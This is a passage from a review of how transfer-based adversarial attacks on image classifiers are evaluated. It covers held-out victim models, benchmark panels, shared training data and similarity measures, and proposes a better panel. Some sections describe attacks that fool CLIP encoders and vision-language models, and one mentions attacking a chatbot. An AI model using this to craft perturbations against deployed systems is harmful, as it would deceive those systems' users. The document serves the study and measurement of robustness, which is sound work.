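The gain averages 16.5 points on the pseudo-victims and 6.6 on the other victims. Averaging over all nine would have given 8.8, which overestimates the gain on models that the attack did not use by about a third.

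A further experiment tests two networks both as pseudo-victims and as held-out victims. Inception-ResNet-v2 becomes 18.5 points easier to fool when it is the only pseudo-victim, but only 6.8 points easier when Inception-v3 is. Inception-v3 becomes 14.7 points easier to fool when it is the only pseudo-victim and 11.3 points easier when Inception-ResNet-v2 is. Much of the extra gain on a pseudo-victim therefore comes from its role in the attack, not just from how easy it is to fool.

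BETAK separates the roles clearly, but its seven other victims are not fully independent of the attack. Three of them are defended versions of the pseudo-victims' architectures. Liu and colleagues also justify their choice of pseudo-victims partly by its good results on the reported victims, so those victims also serve as validation models. BPA uses only the ResNet-50, while BETAK has gradients from three networks. A baseline that attacks all three together would show how much of the gain comes from the new method rather than the extra models.

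### Fifteen new victims for TA-Bench

TA-Bench checks more broadly whether tuned settings work on new victims. Li and colleagues tuned each attack on the benchmark's ten models, using 500 images kept apart from the test images. The ten are therefore validation victims, even though the benchmark's main results come from them. Li and colleagues then tested the attacks, with the same settings, on fifteen other models: seven convolutional networks and eight transformers.

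The main conclusions held on the new models. MoreBayesian was still the best way to retrain a surrogate with the stronger optimisation procedure, and NAA was still the best change to the gradient calculation with I-FGSM. But the best attack overall changed. On the original models, the attack on every block's class token, run on DeiT-B, was best and reduced the victims' average accuracy to 18.61%. LinBP on ConvNeXt-B was second at 18.81%. On the new models, LinBP came first at 30.81%, and the class-token attack left an accuracy of 36.42%, behind at least four other combinations of attack and surrogate.

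Li and colleagues attribute the change to a slight shift in the distribution of victims. A lead of 0.2 points was too small to establish a winner anyway. But the new results also suggest that tuned attacks help less on models that were not used in the tuning. The next table shows how much further each method reduces victim accuracy than the stronger procedure alone, using the same surrogate.

| Method and surrogate | Benefit on the original victims (points) | Benefit on the fifteen new victims (points) |
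|---|---|---|
| Class-token attack, DeiT-B | 18.0 | 12.4 |
| LinBP, ConvNeXt-B | 14.8 | 11.7 |
| Skip gradient, Swin-B | 21.0 | 16.8 |
| MoreBayesian, ResNet-50 | 8.6 | 5.3 |
| LGV, ResNet-50 | 3.9 | 1.6 |

All five methods still help, but each loses between a fifth and three-fifths of its benefit. ILA++, a later version of ILA, loses all of its smaller advantage over the stronger procedure. It leads by 0.9 points when averaged over all ten surrogates and the original victims, but trails by 0.3 on the new victims.

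Overfitting to the original ten models would produce this pattern, but it would also appear if the fifteen new victims were harder to attack, and many of them are large models. Tuning on the fifteen and testing on the ten would help separate the two explanations. If the benefits shrank then too, overfitting would be the more likely cause.

The check is also weak evidence about unfamiliar designs. Six of the fifteen models are larger or later relatives of models in the original ten, such as ViT-L, DeiT-L and ConvNeXt V2-L. Others, including ResNeXt-101 and SENet-154, build on ResNet. A few, such as the hybrid MaxViT, are less closely related, but the results are averages over all fifteen, so they don't show how the attacks did on those few.

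### When a whole field tunes to one panel

Researchers can collectively overfit to a panel of victim models even if none of them deliberately tunes on it. They have reported results on the same seven networks since 2017. Attacks that did well on those networks were probably more likely to be published, and later researchers built on their components and default settings. Someone who adopts those defaults now may be using choices that earlier researchers made after looking at the seven networks, even if they never looked at those networks while designing their own attack.

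*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) gives some reason to think that the damage to rankings is limited. It compared tuning ordinary machine-learning models on a validation set with tuning them on the test set. Tuning on the test set inflated the results on every benchmark, but the same settings were often best either way. Rankings rarely changed when all the models had been tuned on the same data, but comparisons between a test-tuned model and a validation-tuned one favoured the test-tuned model.

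By analogy, the old panel may still rank attacks fairly if they were all tuned to it equally, even though the success rates are too high. This argument is weaker for victims than for images, because a panel has only a handful of networks and the models of interest are often of other kinds. Nobody appears to have measured this overfitting for transfer attacks. One could test for it by training new copies of the seven networks and rerunning the published attacks on them. A drop in success would suggest that the attacks had become tuned to the particular weights, although the test would miss any tuning to the architectures.

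### Shared training data

A victim can be held out in every respect described so far and still have been trained on the same images as the surrogate. Suya and colleagues classify attacks by whether the attacker's data overlaps completely, partially or not at all with the distribution of the victim's training data. A downloaded surrogate is classified by the data it was trained on, even if the attacker has none of that data. Using an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 to attack an ImageNet-trained vision transformer is therefore a case of complete overlap, even though their architectures differ.

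In the transfer attacks that Suya and colleagues surveyed, the most common assumption is that the attacker's data overlaps completely with the victim's. Almost all evaluations with ImageNet models rely on this assumption. Li and colleagues state it explicitly, saying that the attacker knows nothing about the victim except its training data. Suya and colleagues found no transfer attack designed for someone with plenty of pictures that overlap only partly, or not at all, with the victim's distribution. They expect this situation to be common in practice, since anyone can collect roughly similar pictures online but few can sample from a company's private data.

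Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of shared data directly in *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*. They trained a surrogate and a victim with the same architecture, each on half the available training pictures, and varied the share of pictures and classes the two had in common. They defined success as the drop in the victim's accuracy on test pictures from the shared classes. The table gives the correlation between each kind of overlap and success. Mini-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 100 classes.

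| Dataset | Correlation of shared pictures with success | Correlation of shared classes with success |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10 | −0.43 | 0.66 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.81 | −0.31 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 0.82 | 0.22 |

On the two datasets with 100 classes, attacks were clearly more successful when the surrogate and victim shared more training images. On CIFAR-10, attacks tended to be less successful when the models shared more images. This is consistent with the later finding that attacks built from training checkpoints still worked on CIFAR-10 when the surrogate and victim had no training images in common. An experiment on CIFAR-10 may therefore be a poor guide to ImageNet.

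These correlations measure how consistently success rises with overlap, but not how much it rises. The perturbation limit was 0.3, about 77/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, which is far above the usual limits on ImageNet. Richards and colleagues also ran a few ImageNet tests, but only once each and with at most 100 shared classes. They estimated that the full study would take about 40,000 GPU hours, which helps explain why such experiments are rare.

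Part of the irregularity came from the classes, because an ordinary attack may push a picture towards a class that the surrogate knows and the victim doesn't. Richards and colleagues therefore switched off random classes in the surrogate's output and averaged the perturbation over many such versions. With this attack, success on CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet depended very little on how many classes the models shared, and it fell steadily as they shared fewer pictures. They suggest running the attack with no shared pictures and few shared classes to estimate a lower bound on an attacker's success.

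Models trained on separate pictures may still share a dataset. The two models in this study had no pictures in common, but they learned from halves of one collection, with the same sources and labelling. Under Suya and colleagues' definition, the overlap is still complete if the classes are the same. *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (2023) goes further by varying the source of the data, as well as the architecture and the balance between classes.

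*Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer When the Source and Target Models Have No Label Space Overlap?* (2021) trains its surrogates, a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121, on one set of 15 broad ImageNet categories and its six victims on a separate set. The attack is tuned without querying the victims, so they are also held out from the choice of settings. The surrogates and victims are still linked, because all the images come from ImageNet and four of the six victims are ResNets, DenseNets or close relatives.

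Commercial image-recognition services come closer to a fully held-out victim, since outsiders usually know neither their architecture nor their training data. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) tested attacks on such services, including those of Amazon and Baidu. It did not search for the best settings on them because that would have cost too much, and it warns that its conclusions apply only to the settings it chose. Tuning on the services might have revealed stronger attacks, but it would have made them validation victims.

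## What panels have been proposed, and how would one build a defensible one?

Since 2023, several research groups have tested attacks on broader panels, each of which avoids some faults of the seven customary networks. None of these panels combines varied designs, modern robust models and victims that were not used to develop the attack. An author can assemble such a panel from public models with little extra effort, but first has to decide what the evaluation is meant to show, because the choice of victims depends on that claim.

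### Six published panels

Wang and colleagues observe that researchers often struggle to choose a benchmark because the field lacks common evaluation criteria. The table below compares six panels that authors could adopt or adapt. The largest has 31 victims, which Chen, Zhang and colleagues used in *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) to test an attack that combines several surrogates.

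| Panel | Year | Victims | Ordinary models | Robust or defended models | Held out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 2023 | 18 | 4 convolutional, 7 transformers, 4 spiking, 3 dynamic | none | Partly: 7 also serve as surrogates |
| TA-Bench (Li and colleagues) | 2023 | 10, plus 15 in a later check | 5 convolutional, 4 transformers, 1 Mixer; then 7 convolutional, 8 transformers | 3, in one comparison | The 15 are; the 10 served for tuning |
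| BlackboxBench (Zheng and colleagues) | 2023 | 17 | 12 convolutional, 2 transformers | 3 adversarially trained | Partly: averages include one to five surrogates |
| Chen and colleagues | 2023 | 31 | 13 convolutional, 3 transformer-type | 8 adversarially trained, 7 with other defences | Partly: 13 share a surrogate's basic architecture |
| TransferBench (Brau and colleagues) | 2025 | vary by scenario | related or unrelated to the surrogates | in a separate scenario | No: attacks may query the victim |
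| Wang and colleagues | 2026 | 13 | 4 convolutional, 4 transformer-type | 5 defences | Partly: averages include the surrogate |

In BlackboxBench, Zheng and colleagues average each attack's success rate over all 17 models, including its surrogates, which can change the result. Most of their attacks use only ResNet-50 as the surrogate, but those that combine surrogates use five models. Suppose two attacks always fool their own surrogates and succeed 70% of the time on every other model. The attack with one surrogate then averages 71.8% and the attack with five averages 78.8%, although they transfer equally well.

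One of the benchmark's conclusions depends on counting the surrogates as victims. The best pair of attacks that Zheng and colleagues tested combined SIA, which transforms different parts of the image in different ways, with an attack that uses five surrogates. Its success rate averaged 78.5%, compared with 75.1% across all pairs that include SIA. If the best pair always fools its five surrogates, it succeeds about 69.5% of the time on the other twelve models. Under the same assumption, a pair with one surrogate and an average of 75.1% would succeed about 73.5% of the time on the other sixteen. These two rates cover different sets of victims, so they don't prove that the order reverses, but the published averages can't show which pair transfers better.

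### One model of each type

Chen and colleagues chose most of their victims by a rule. They went through TorchVision, a widely used library of trained networks, and RobustBench, and took one model of each type on offer. From TorchVision they got 16 ordinarily trained victims:

- *convolutional networks:* AlexNet, VGG-16, GoogLeNet, Inception-v3, ResNet-152, DenseNet-121, SqueezeNet, ShuffleNet-v2, MobileNet-v3, EfficientNet-B0, MNasNet, RegNetX-400MF and ConvNeXt-T
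- *transformer-type models:* ViT-B/16, Swin-S and MaxViT-T, a hybrid.

The eight adversarially trained victims are two Inception-type networks from 2016–2018 (one is IncRes-v2ens), four ResNets and two sizes of XCiT, a newer transformer. Chen and colleagues then added seven other prominent defences, including HGD, NRP and DiffPure.

The rule's great advantage is that an author can't quietly drop a design on which the attack does badly. It doesn't specify which member of a series to take, though, and Chen and colleagues took the largest ResNet but the smallest EfficientNet. It also counts whatever the library lists under a separate name as a "type", so the three transformer-type models have only 19% of the weight among the ordinary victims. The rule is looser for the robust victims, since three of the ResNets had much the same kind of adversarial training.

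The rule also doesn't take the surrogates into account. In the main experiment, these were four ordinary ResNets, a robust ResNet-50 and a robust XCiT. Six of the seven extra defences protect a ResNet-50, possibly the same network that served as a surrogate. In a second experiment with only the four ordinary ResNets as surrogates, the momentum attack fooled four of these defended classifiers 96.7% to 98.4% of the time. We can learn little about transfer from such results, because the attacker had the underlying classifier or a closely related one.

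The second experiment is nevertheless a good example of why a broad panel is useful. Chen and colleagues' attack, CWA, searches for a perturbation that lies near the best one for each surrogate and in a region where the loss changes slowly. The next table compares SSA, an existing attack that alters the image's frequency content before each gradient calculation, with SSA and CWA combined. The means are calculated from the published results for individual victims.

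| Victims | SSA | SSA with CWA |
|---|---|---|
| 13 convolutional networks | 96.9% | 98.6% |
| 3 transformer-type models | 84.1% | 77.1% |
| 8 adversarially trained models | 49.2% | 44.9% |
| 7 other defences | 94.6% | 89.8% |
| All 31 | 82.8% | 80.7% |

Adding CWA to SSA helps on every convolutional network but hurts on all three transformer-type models and on seven of the eight adversarially trained ones. Chen and colleagues write that the combination remains superior with these less diverse surrogates. A panel of only convolutional networks would support that claim, but across their 31 victims the combination does slightly worse than SSA alone.

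One component of CWA beats the momentum attack on ViT-B/16 by nearly 30 points when the surrogates include the robust XCiT, but trails it by four when they are all ResNets. Chen and colleagues attribute the gain to having a surrogate similar to the victim.

Their panel also allows a direct comparison between old and new defended models. SSA attacks crafted on the four ResNets fool IncRes-v2ens 74.7% of the time and the robust XCiT-L12 26.0% of the time. Both rates include ordinary errors, but the gap of nearly 49 points leaves little doubt that the older defence is now much easier to fool.

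### Models in use, or as many designs as possible?

To support claims about deployed classifiers, a panel needs victims that resemble the models in use, while comparing attacks or supporting claims about shared flaws requires as many designs as possible. Nobody keeps a public register of deployed models. Download counts are probably the best substitute, but they include automatic downloads and miss private models.

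If the two aims conflict, it is safer to cover different model designs than to sample popular models. Readers can later weight each family's results by its estimated use, but they can't recover results for a family that the panel left out.

Including rarely used designs in a panel can distort the ranking of attacks when all the results are averaged together. Yu and colleagues' panel includes four spiking networks, a design that few products use. LinBP beats the skip-gradient attack in the ordinary mean only because of these four networks. Without them, the skip-gradient attack leads by 30.6% to 30.0%.

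The spiking networks are converted from ordinary convolutional networks, so they add less variety than one might expect. The basic attack fools the spiking VGG-16 about as often as the ordinary VGG-16. Rare designs are worth testing, but their results belong in a separate column when the claim is about deployed models.

### Choosing victims by measured similarity

Zheng and colleagues provide further evidence that architecture names are a poor guide to which victims are related. They tested every pairing of twelve models, three sizes each of ResNet, ConvNeXt, ViT and Swin. Attacks transferred well within each family, but also between ConvNeXt and Swin, which agrees with Hwang and colleagues' clusters. For one attack, the best surrogate against a robust ResNet-50 was a robust ConvNeXt-B, not an ordinary ResNet-50.

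Perhaps, then, one should measure how alike two networks are and ignore their names. Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, propose this for choosing surrogates. Their reader is an organisation that wants to test its own classifier before release and can't try every surrogate that an attacker might use. The measure is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the internal activations of two networks on the same images. For each network, the evaluator builds a matrix that records how similar its activations are for every pair of images. If *K* and *L* are the two matrices,

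$$\mathrm{CKA}(K,L)=\frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,K)\;\mathrm{HSIC}(L,L)}}$$

where HSIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, measures how closely the entries of the two matrices vary together. A score of 1 means that both networks find the same images alike, and 0 means that their similarities are unrelated.

Cox and Bunzel recommend at least three surrogates, preferably five or more. At least one should have a similarity score of about 0.55 or higher with the organisation's classifier, and at least one should score about 0.35 or lower. They reason that a similar surrogate shares many of the classifier's weaknesses and a dissimilar one may reveal others.

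They report no experiments of their own. The suggested thresholds come from *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (Klause and Bunzel, 2025), which compared 20 convolutional networks and no transformers. All the similarity scores lay between 0.32 and 0.57. The most similar pair was SqueezeNet and MNASNet, two small networks of different design. When Klause and Bunzel compared only layers at similar depths, the scores ranged more widely, from 0.40 to 0.75, and were higher within the VGG, ResNet and RegNet families.

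Neither score had a consistent correlation with transfer success. A decision tree, which predicts by applying a series of yes-or-no tests to the data, did better for untargeted black-box attacks, predicting their success to within one percentage point for 74% of the test pairs. For untargeted PGD and FGSM, the gradient attacks that most transfer attacks build on, it was that accurate for only 1.3% of the pairs and did worse overall than always guessing the average.

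Even the better result is doubtful. The tree's inputs included the number of layers in each network, which nearly identifies the network, and a random split put the same networks in the training and test pairs. The tree may have learned only how often each network fails. Eight of the fourteen attack versions also succeeded 92% to 94% of the time when transferred, which is odd because direct attacks averaged 87%. Something other than the perturbations, such as the networks' ordinary errors, may account for many of these successes.

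*Towards Predicting the Success of Transfer-based Attacks by Quantifying Shared Feature Representations* (2024) uses a different measure, the distance between two networks' representations. This distance had a correlation of −0.56 with the success of FGSM, so it accounts for about 31% of the variation in success for that one attack.

CKA could in principle be used to choose victims as well as surrogates, because the score is the same in both directions. But Cox and Bunzel's rule compares every candidate with one fixed model, and two victims that both differ from the surrogate may still be near copies of each other. A panel would therefore need the scores for all pairs of victims. On present evidence, CKA is useful at most for spotting near duplicates, not for deciding which victims count as related.

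A measure based on adversarial perturbations seems more promising. For each classifier, Zheng and colleagues train a generative model of the perturbations likely to fool it on a given image, then use 100,000 samples to estimate how far the distributions for two classifiers diverge. This "adversarial divergence" closely follows the transfer rates among their twelve models, but it requires training an extra network for every candidate. Hwang and colleagues' score is simpler because it needs only an ordinary attack between each pair of models.

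If evaluators measure relatedness with the attack they are about to test and then exclude the victims it fools most easily, they bias the result against that attack. They should instead measure relatedness with a basic attack, such as I-FGSM, and fix the groups before running anything else.

### CLIP encoders as victims

Nearly all the ordinary victims in the published panels were trained on ImageNet's labeled images, as the surrogates were. CLIP models are an easily available exception. CLIP trains an image encoder and a text encoder together on images and captions from the web, so that an image and its caption receive similar vectors. To classify an image with CLIP, one writes a short text for each class and chooses the class whose text vector is closest to the image's vector. Many vision-language models, which answer questions about images, contain a CLIP image encoder, so these encoders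 are also relevant to claims about deployed systems.

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, used nine CLIP encoders (seven transformers and two ResNets) as victims. They kept all nine out of their pool of surrogates, which had up to 64 other CLIP encoders. Their attack computes a single perturbation for all images, with a limit of 12/255. At each step it favours the surrogates that the perturbation has fooled least so far.

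On ImageNet pictures, this perturbation lowered the victims' accuracy by 63.4% of its original value. The best perturbation from a method designed for ordinary image classifiers lowered it by 30.9%, though the two methods differ in more than their surrogates. CLIP encoders are therefore vulnerable to such attacks too. Huang and colleagues also found that attacks transfer better from transformers to ResNets than from ResNets to transformers, as they do among ImageNet classifiers.

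A CLIP victim can be related to a CLIP surrogate. The victims include a very large transformer trained with MetaCLIP, and a smaller transformer trained on MetaCLIP's data was among the surrogates that the attack selected most often. Five of the nine victims also come from the same developer, OpenAI. If the surrogate is an ImageNet classifier, however, CLIP encoders differ from it in training data and training objective, and some also differ in architecture.

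X-TransferBench, which Huang and colleagues published with the attack, is a collection of ready-made perturbations, not a panel of victims, but it can help an evaluator build one. Adding a stored perturbation to an image requires no gradient calculations, so the evaluator can quickly check whether a candidate victim is too weak or too resistant to show much difference between attacks. This check will probably make CLIP victims look weaker than others because the perturbations come from CLIP surrogates.

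Vision-language models fit less well into a panel of classifiers because they answer in sentences. Huang and colleagues' strongest perturbation lowered one model's captioning score by 64.1% and another's question-answering score by 4.0%. Those tasks differ so much that neither figure should be averaged with rates of mislabelled images.

### A panel for one stated claim

Suppose an author wants to claim that attack A fools unseen ImageNet classifiers more often than attack B when both use an ordinary ResNet-50 as surrogate and a limit of 8/255. That limit is a compromise. At 16/255 many attacks already approach 100% on ordinary victims, and at 4/255 most barely affect robust ones. The author could proceed as follows:

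1. *List the families.* Put models together if attacks transfer easily between them, whatever their names. ConvNeXt and Swin would share a group on this basis, and robust models form a group of their own because of their training.
2. *Draw within each family.* List the public models available on a stated date and draw three per group at random, with a published seed. Redraw if two victims in a group share both architecture and training recipe. A single victim per family could not show how much results vary inside it.
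3. *Add robust models.* Take them from the upper part of the leaderboard and from different architectures. Test them with a robust surrogate as well, and report those results separately.
4. *Set the surrogate's relatives apart.* Leave out ResNets and close variants such as ResNeXt, along with any defence that protects a ResNet. Report a few of them in their own column, for readers who care about an attacker who knows the family.
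5. *Reserve a held-out part.* In each group, use one victim for tuning both attacks, with equal effort for each. Run the other two only once, when all settings are final.
6. *Fix the versions.* Publish the exact weight files, the library version, the resizing and cropping, and the texts used with CLIP. BlackboxBench sets a good example by listing a source and a clean accuracy for each model.
7. *Set a date for renewal,* for instance two years after the draw.

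The groups might look like this:

| Group | Examples of candidates | For tuning | Held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older convolutional networks | VGG-19, MobileNet-v3, EfficientNet-B0 | 1 | 2 |
| ConvNeXt and Swin | ConvNeXt-B, Swin-S, Swin-B | 1 | 2 |
| Hybrids and other staged transformers | PiT, Visformer, MaxViT-T | 1 | 2 |
| Plain vision transformers | ViT-B/16, DeiT-B, BEiT-B | 1 | 2 |
| Patch mixers and state-space models | Mixer-B, two sizes of VMamba | 1 | 2 |
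| CLIP encoders | ViT-L/14 (OpenAI), ViT-B/16 (SigLIP), ViT-H/14 (CLIPA) | 1 | 2 |
| Adversarially trained models | ConvNeXt-L, Swin-L, XCiT-L12 | 1 | 2 |
| **Total** | | **7** | **14** |

The author deliberately leaves Inception-v3 out of the first group because researchers have developed attacks on it for years. The author tests 31 victims in all, including three relatives of the surrogate and the seven customary networks, which are listed in separate columns.

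The main result is the difference between the two attacks on the 14 held-out victims, averaged within each group and then across groups. With seven groups, a 95% interval extends about 2.4 standard errors on either side, far fewer than with the two groups in the comparison of L2T and DeCoWA. The standard error also shrinks as groups are added, so the interval is about a tenth as wide if the difference between attacks varies as much from group to group in both comparisons. This calculation treats the groups as independent draws from a wider population, which is only roughly true.

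The choice of images needs less effort. Zheng and colleagues drew five random sets of 1,000 ImageNet pictures, one per class, and the attacks' results and rankings hardly changed. But the author should count success on each victim only over the pictures it labels correctly before the attack. If the test included only pictures that all 31 victims label correctly, it would lose many of the harder ones because the robust models mislabel them, and every new victim would change the test set for the others.

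### Objections to a broad panel

For the strongest attacks, testing on more victims adds little computation, which weakens the most obvious objection to a large panel. An attack with ten steps and 20 gradients per step needs 200 forward-backward passes per image. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass, so the attack takes about as much as 600 forward passes. Testing the image on 31 victims takes the equivalent of another 31 forward passes if the victims are as large as the surrogate. Going from seven victims to 31 therefore adds about 4% to the total.

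The saving depends on the victims and the attack. If the average victim needs ten times as much computation as the surrogate, testing on the 31 victims adds about half as much computation as the attack uses. For an attack with only one gradient per step, testing takes about as much computation as the attack, even with small victims. But testing 1,000 images on 31 victims requires only 31,000 forward passes, fewer than it takes to measure one model's accuracy on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. Defences such as DiffPure are an exception because they run a large image generator many times for each image.

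Extra surrogates are the main reason an experiment needs a lot of compute. Testing each one separately repeats the whole attack, which adds the equivalent of another 600 forward passes per image. Combining surrogates in one attack also takes more compute. In an experiment by Huang and colleagues, computing a perturbation took 0.3 GPU-days with one surrogate per step and 8.0 with 16. Chen and colleagues note that the compute required usually keeps the number of surrogates small. An author with limited compute should therefore cut surrogates before victims, and limit the claim to the surrogates used.

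Reporting the seven customary networks in a separate column mostly answers the objection that a new panel breaks comparability with older results. Publishing a result for every victim helps more, because later researchers can average over the models that both studies used.

A larger panel also gives authors more ways to find a flattering result. If two attacks were equally good and each had an even chance of leading in each of seven independent groups, an author's own attack would lead in at least one group 99% of the time. Authors can guard against this by stating the main comparison, the groups and their weights before testing on the held-out victims, and by reporting every group afterwards. Publishing the list with a date makes later changes visible.

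The hardest objection to answer is that researchers will tune their attacks to any fixed panel once they know which victims it holds out, as probably happened with the Inception one. Keeping the victims secret would prevent this, as it did in the final of the 2017 competition, but then somebody has to run everyone's attacks, and outsiders can't check the results.

Renewing the panel regularly avoids both problems. If each new draw uses only models released since the previous one, no attack published before their release can have been tuned on them. The organisers can rerun a few well-known attacks on the old and new victims, so that readers can tell a better attack from an easier panel. They should also keep the retired weight files so that earlier experiments can be repeated, which is not always possible with commercial victims. Chen and colleagues tested their attack on Google's chatbot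 Bard in 2023, and nobody can repeat the experiment because Google has since replaced the models behind it.
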